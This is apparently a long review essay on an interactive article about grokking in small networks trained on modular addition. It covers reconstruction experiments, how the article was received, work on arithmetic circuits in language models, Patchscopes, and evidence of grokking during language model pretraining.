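If training gradually strengthens the general rule, traces of it should be present before accuracy on unseen examples rises. Swaroop looked for these traces in 256-neuron networks trained on addition mod 97, some with deliberately wrong answers in the training data. With 30% wrong answers, the networks scored 0.40% on unseen sums, worse than guessing. Swaroop then identified the main frequency and phases of each neuron and replaced its weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%.

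The same procedure also worked on networks that were trained without wrong answers and had just memorized their training data. These networks scored 0% on unseen sums, and their rebuilt versions scored 85%. Random weights rebuilt the same way gave only chance accuracy, so the result depends on something the networks had learned.

At memorization, the networks had the beginnings of the algorithm but not the finished version. The reconstruction supplies a large part of the solution by using perfect waves of equal size. When Swaroop kept the sizes and biases that the networks had learned, the score at memorization fell from 85% to 55%. In a subset of these runs, only about 16% of the neurons at that point had the same main frequency in their input and output weights.

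*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports a similar result without replacing the weights with ideal waves of equal size. Its networks learned addition mod 113 from training data in which up to 80% of the answers were wrong. Keeping only the strongest frequency of each neuron gave near-perfect accuracy on unseen sums. The removed frequencies were mostly responsible for fitting the wrong answers.

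Picking out the most useful neurons and discarding the rest helped much less. The memorizing and generalizing solutions overlap within the same neurons, so a network does not switch from one set of neurons to another when it generalizes. This agrees with the gradual change that Pearce and colleagues saw in the weights. The overlap also means that a network can have learned the rule and still fail on unseen examples, because what it has memorized outweighs the rule's effect on its output.

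The argument from small weights is therefore most convincing for the 1s and 0s task with L1 decay, where the irrelevant weights visibly disappear. For modular addition, training does favor small weights whenever researchers use weight decay, but networks can grok without it. It is doubtful that generalizing takes less weight than memorizing in the multiplied-out tables of the 24-neuron network, and more plausible for their factors, although Pearce and colleagues do not compare the memorizing and generalizing solutions at equal loss. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that weight decay, when used, helps remove the parts of the weights that serve only memorization, which can allow a partly formed rule to produce correct answers.

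## How the article was received, and whether its approach reached larger models

In the abstract on Google's research site, Pearce and colleagues say their article illustrates mechanistic interpretability, which they call an exciting emerging field. They also announced it to AI safety researchers as an introduction to the field. Readers liked the article and a workshop honored it, but this does not establish that it popularized mechanistic interpretability, since some of the coverage was only about grokking.

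### Readers, reviewers and reporters

On 10 August 2023, Agaram (2023) shared the article with Future of Coding, an online community, where someone replied that it was a better overview than the first paper they had read on grokking. In replies to the authors' announcement, one reader called the article a delightful exposition, and another praised the smooth animations but admitted to not understanding the topic at all.

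A post on a Valparaiso University blog, *Grokking in Machine Learning*, recommends the article as a bit technical but readable for people who know the basics of ReLU. Pearce had said the series was meant for people outside the field, many of whom lack that background. The post also states that memorization has so far been easier than generalization in large language models. The article doesn't report this finding, since all its experiments are on tiny networks.

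The article's most formal recognition came from VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization. The VISxAI (2023) program lists it as one of five presentations in a half-hour online session on 18 October. Submissions had to be visual and interactive. Authors could add a conventional paper, but the organizers warned that reviewers might ignore it. One attendee named the article as one of two favorites in a blog post titled *Visualization for AI Explainability*.

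The article is also in the workshop's hall of fame, which appears on the website of VISxAI's *8th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2025). The organizers give awards for best submissions and honorable mentions, but the list does not separate the two. The only other entry for 2023, *Understanding and Comparing Multi-Modal Models* (Humer, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), received a Best Submission Award, according to its project page. Pearce and colleagues may have shared that award or received an honorable mention. Either award would recognize how well the article explains its subject, without confirming that the explanation is correct.

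Pearce gave the closing keynote at the 7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI) in 2024, on why people still mostly use text to interact with AI. Wattenberg gave the 2025 closing keynote. The grokking article can't be the only reason for these invitations, since Pearce had already presented another explorable at the workshop in 2021.

In the press, The Decoder's *Grokking in machine learning* reports that the team trained more than 1,000 small models and that grokking disappears when the settings are wrong. It does not mention mechanistic interpretability or the algorithm for addition. It also mistakenly gives Othello-GPT as an example of grokking. Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on Othello moves, is known for its internal representation of the board, not for delayed generalization.

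Quanta Magazine's long 2024 feature on grokking focuses on the OpenAI team, Nanda and university researchers, and does not mention the article. Nanda and Lieberum had posted their analysis a year before the article appeared, so the subject already had an audience. Pearce and colleagues thank Nanda for helping with the article. It probably brought in some new readers, but a few compliments and an award don't show how many, or whether they went on to learn more about mechanistic interpretability.

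### What a reader can check

The interactive format lets readers examine more training runs than a paper on grokking, which usually has room for one or two that readers have to trust are typical. Here they can click through several runs of the 24-neuron network and look through the results of the thousand networks trained on the 1s and 0s task. In the appendix, they can change the modulus and the number of neurons in the circular construction. Pearce and colleagues still chose which runs to include, so anyone who wants to try other settings needs the published code.

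Linyu Liu and Pinyan Lu, researchers at Huawei, cite the article in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* for the point that modular arithmetic clearly separates learning a rule from memorizing individual answers. They credit the article and a paper by Morwani and colleagues for discussing the exact solution with x², but the proposition they print is a theorem from the Morwani paper. They also cite the article for the observation that ReLU networks generalize better with an odd number of neurons, so they use odd network widths, from 17 to 4,097.

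That choice may matter less than they assume, because the advantage of odd numbers applies to neurons that share one frequency and are evenly spaced around the circle. A network with 1,025 neurons divides them among many frequencies, so a group can still have an even number of neurons.

### Simplify, explain, repeat

Pearce and colleagues admit that modular addition was hard to understand and ask whether there is any hope of understanding larger models. They propose that researchers train a simpler model with more of the structure built in, use it to explain a puzzling part of a larger model, and repeat as needed. The article goes through this cycle once. They used the five-neuron network, with its 20 trained weights and built-in circle, to learn what to look for among the 3,216 weights of the 24-neuron network.

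A model with 3,216 weights is about 160 times the size of one with 20, while a language model with 8 billion weights is about 2.5 million times larger still. Besides dealing with size, the researchers have to guess the right simplification. In this case they had strong hints, because the weights were visibly periodic, the task itself wraps around, and Nanda and colleagues had already found circles in a transformer.

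Liu and Lu's work has the same limitation. They recovered the addition rule from networks full of memorized errors, but their best method worked because they knew the rule was periodic. They suggest that extracting knowledge from other trained networks may also require knowing something about the task's structure.

Pearce also had doubts. In a comment accompanying the announcement, Pearce wrote that mechanistic interpretability was still worth trying on more complex models, but was less sure that it would produce crisp explanations of them. One well-known obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Pearce pointed out that the generalizing solution for modular addition was difficult to work out even though it has no superposition. Removing superposition from larger models would therefore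 not be enough to make them easy to explain.

Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do. He worries that a complete account of one such task might reveal little about why networks generalize.

Nanda, whose best-known early work was on this task, has since called research on toy algorithms overrated. In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind described a change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a concrete safety problem and looks for the simplest method that helps, rather than trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. This is a judgment about where researchers should spend their time. It does not mean that the findings on small networks are wrong, and in at least one area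 they have proved useful for larger ones.

### Addition in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied arithmetic in three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The position on the line increases with the number, while the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Intervening on the helix affected the models' answers, so the models use it.

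Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the clock algorithm, combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of the answer. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers shows how this would work for the last digit. Each number is 36° further around the circle than the one before, so for 36 + 59, the number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of the answer, 95.

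The circles in the article's network had frequencies such as 4, 7 and 26, which have no special meaning. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, and because 67 is prime, all frequencies from 1 to 33 work equally well. The circles of 10 and 100 in language models probably come from their training text, in which people write numbers in base 10.

This is close to what Pearce and colleagues had proposed, since an explanation from a toy network helped researchers interpret part of a much larger one. But it doesn't show that the article was responsible. Tegmark also co-wrote *The Clock and the Pizza*, so the idea could have passed between research papers without the article. The algorithm proposed for the larger model also differs from the one in the article, whose network uses the pizza algorithm rather than the clock.

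Anthropic found a different mixture in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One pathway estimates the size of the answer. Another works out the last digit, using features that respond to particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Together they give 95. The second pathway adds modulo 10 instead of 67, but Anthropic describes it as a lookup table, not as rotation.

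A lookup table is a kind of memorization, but there are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, so a model that has stored them can find the last digit of any sum, including sums it has never seen. This makes the question in the article's title harder to answer about a language model, because the model generalizes partly by using what it has memorized.

Both studies used a task that people understand completely. They show that ideas from toy networks can carry over to larger models when the task is similar. Researchers have no comparable formula to look for when a model writes a summary or answers a legal question.

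### Are single neurons readable?

Every neuron in the 24-neuron network ends up with one dominant frequency, and a reader can see its role from a single row of the heatmap. Recent findings suggest that neurons in language models are more readable than many researchers assumed. These researchers expected superposition to make them much harder to read than neurons in the small network.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. A month later, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is weaker than Cammarata's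 because a neuron could still do different jobs at different times.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, holds a similar view of MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that most resemble the article's network. According to the notes for *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam considers these layers fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects researchers to need different tools for attention and for the stream of information between layers.

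If this is right, the article's method of reading a network neuron by neuron is less dated than it seemed a few years ago. But this does not resolve Pearce's doubt, because the small network's neurons were readable from the start and the hard part was finding out what they computed together.

### Asking the model instead

The team's next explorable, *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), took a different approach, using a language model to put its own internal states into words. Four of the people who worked on the grokking article were among its seven authors, but Pearce and Wattenberg were not. The new explorable entered the VISxAI hall of fame for 2024.

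Their method, Patchscopes, copies a hidden representation (the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next) from one prompt into another. In the main example, the researchers give a 40-layer model the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" and copy the representation of "Wales" from one of the layers. They then run a second prompt, containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by the placeholder x, and replace the representation of x with the copied one. The model continues the pattern and describes whatever the copied numbers represent.

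Repeating this for every layer shows where the model identifies "Diana". To measure this, the researchers had another language model rate how closely each description matched Wikipedia's. The model being studied usually identified people, places and films within its first 20 layers.

Hussein and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with probing, in which researchers train a separate classifier to extract a fact, such as a country's largest city, from the hidden representation. Patchscopes did better in early layers on seven of eight tasks, while probing did better in some later layers on four. They counted a Patchscopes answer as correct if it appeared in any of the first 20 outputs for any layer where they inserted the representation, which made it easier for Patchscopes to succeed.

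Patchscopes works on models far too large for a heatmap of all their weights, though its explanations are less complete. It can show that a layer contains enough information to identify Diana, but not which weights produced that information. Its descriptions can also be wrong, as Hussein and colleagues acknowledge.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is less reliable still. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 is carried. Anthropic had found no sign of that method in the pathways it traced. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether training can fix this problem by fine-tuning models to explain what happens inside themselves or other models. For all three types of explanation tested, the paper reports evidence of privileged access, meaning that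 a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Such training needs correct explanations to learn from, so it still relies on methods that examine the network directly.

### Does grokking happen in language models?

By August 2023, other researchers had already found that small networks trained on images, text and tables could grok within certain ranges of settings. Pearce and colleagues suggested that the largest models might be grokking many things at different speeds. They also hoped for tools that could detect when a model was repeating memorized text.

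Testing this is difficult because a language model sees most of its training text only once or a few times, whereas the article's networks train on the same few thousand examples repeatedly. A language model therefore has no long period in which it has fitted the whole training set and continues to train on it.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that grokking occurs in language models of practical size under these conditions, but that a model goes from memorizing to generalizing at different times for different groups of training data. This agrees with what Pearce and colleagues suggested, and would explain why the overall curves look smooth. Suppose a model learns 100 skills, and its accuracy on each one jumps from 0 to 100% at a different moment. Its average accuracy then rises one point at a time, with no visible jump.

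The models in this study have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer sends a piece of text to only a few of its sub-networks, or experts. The researchers followed each piece of text's path through the experts. As the model began to generalize, the paths for different samples became more similar, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. They turned these changes into two measures that track generalization during training with almost no extra computation and without a separate test. These measures are close to the tool that Pearce and colleagues hoped for, although they depend on a design that many models do not have.

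In earlier work, a transformer with 162 million weights, trained on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), learned to copy from earlier text in a way that resembled grokking. The ability emerged together with induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalization in grammar. It uses BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The researchers test versions of a model saved at different points in pretraining to see when it begins to generalize, and examine how its internal representations change at that time.

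The word "analogue" in that title is sensibly cautious. The article's explanation of grokking applies once the training loss is close to zero. Language models don't reach that point during ordinary pretraining, because no one can predict every next word of new text. A delay before they learn a grammatical rule could therefore have a different cause, even if the accuracy curve has the same shape as in grokking.
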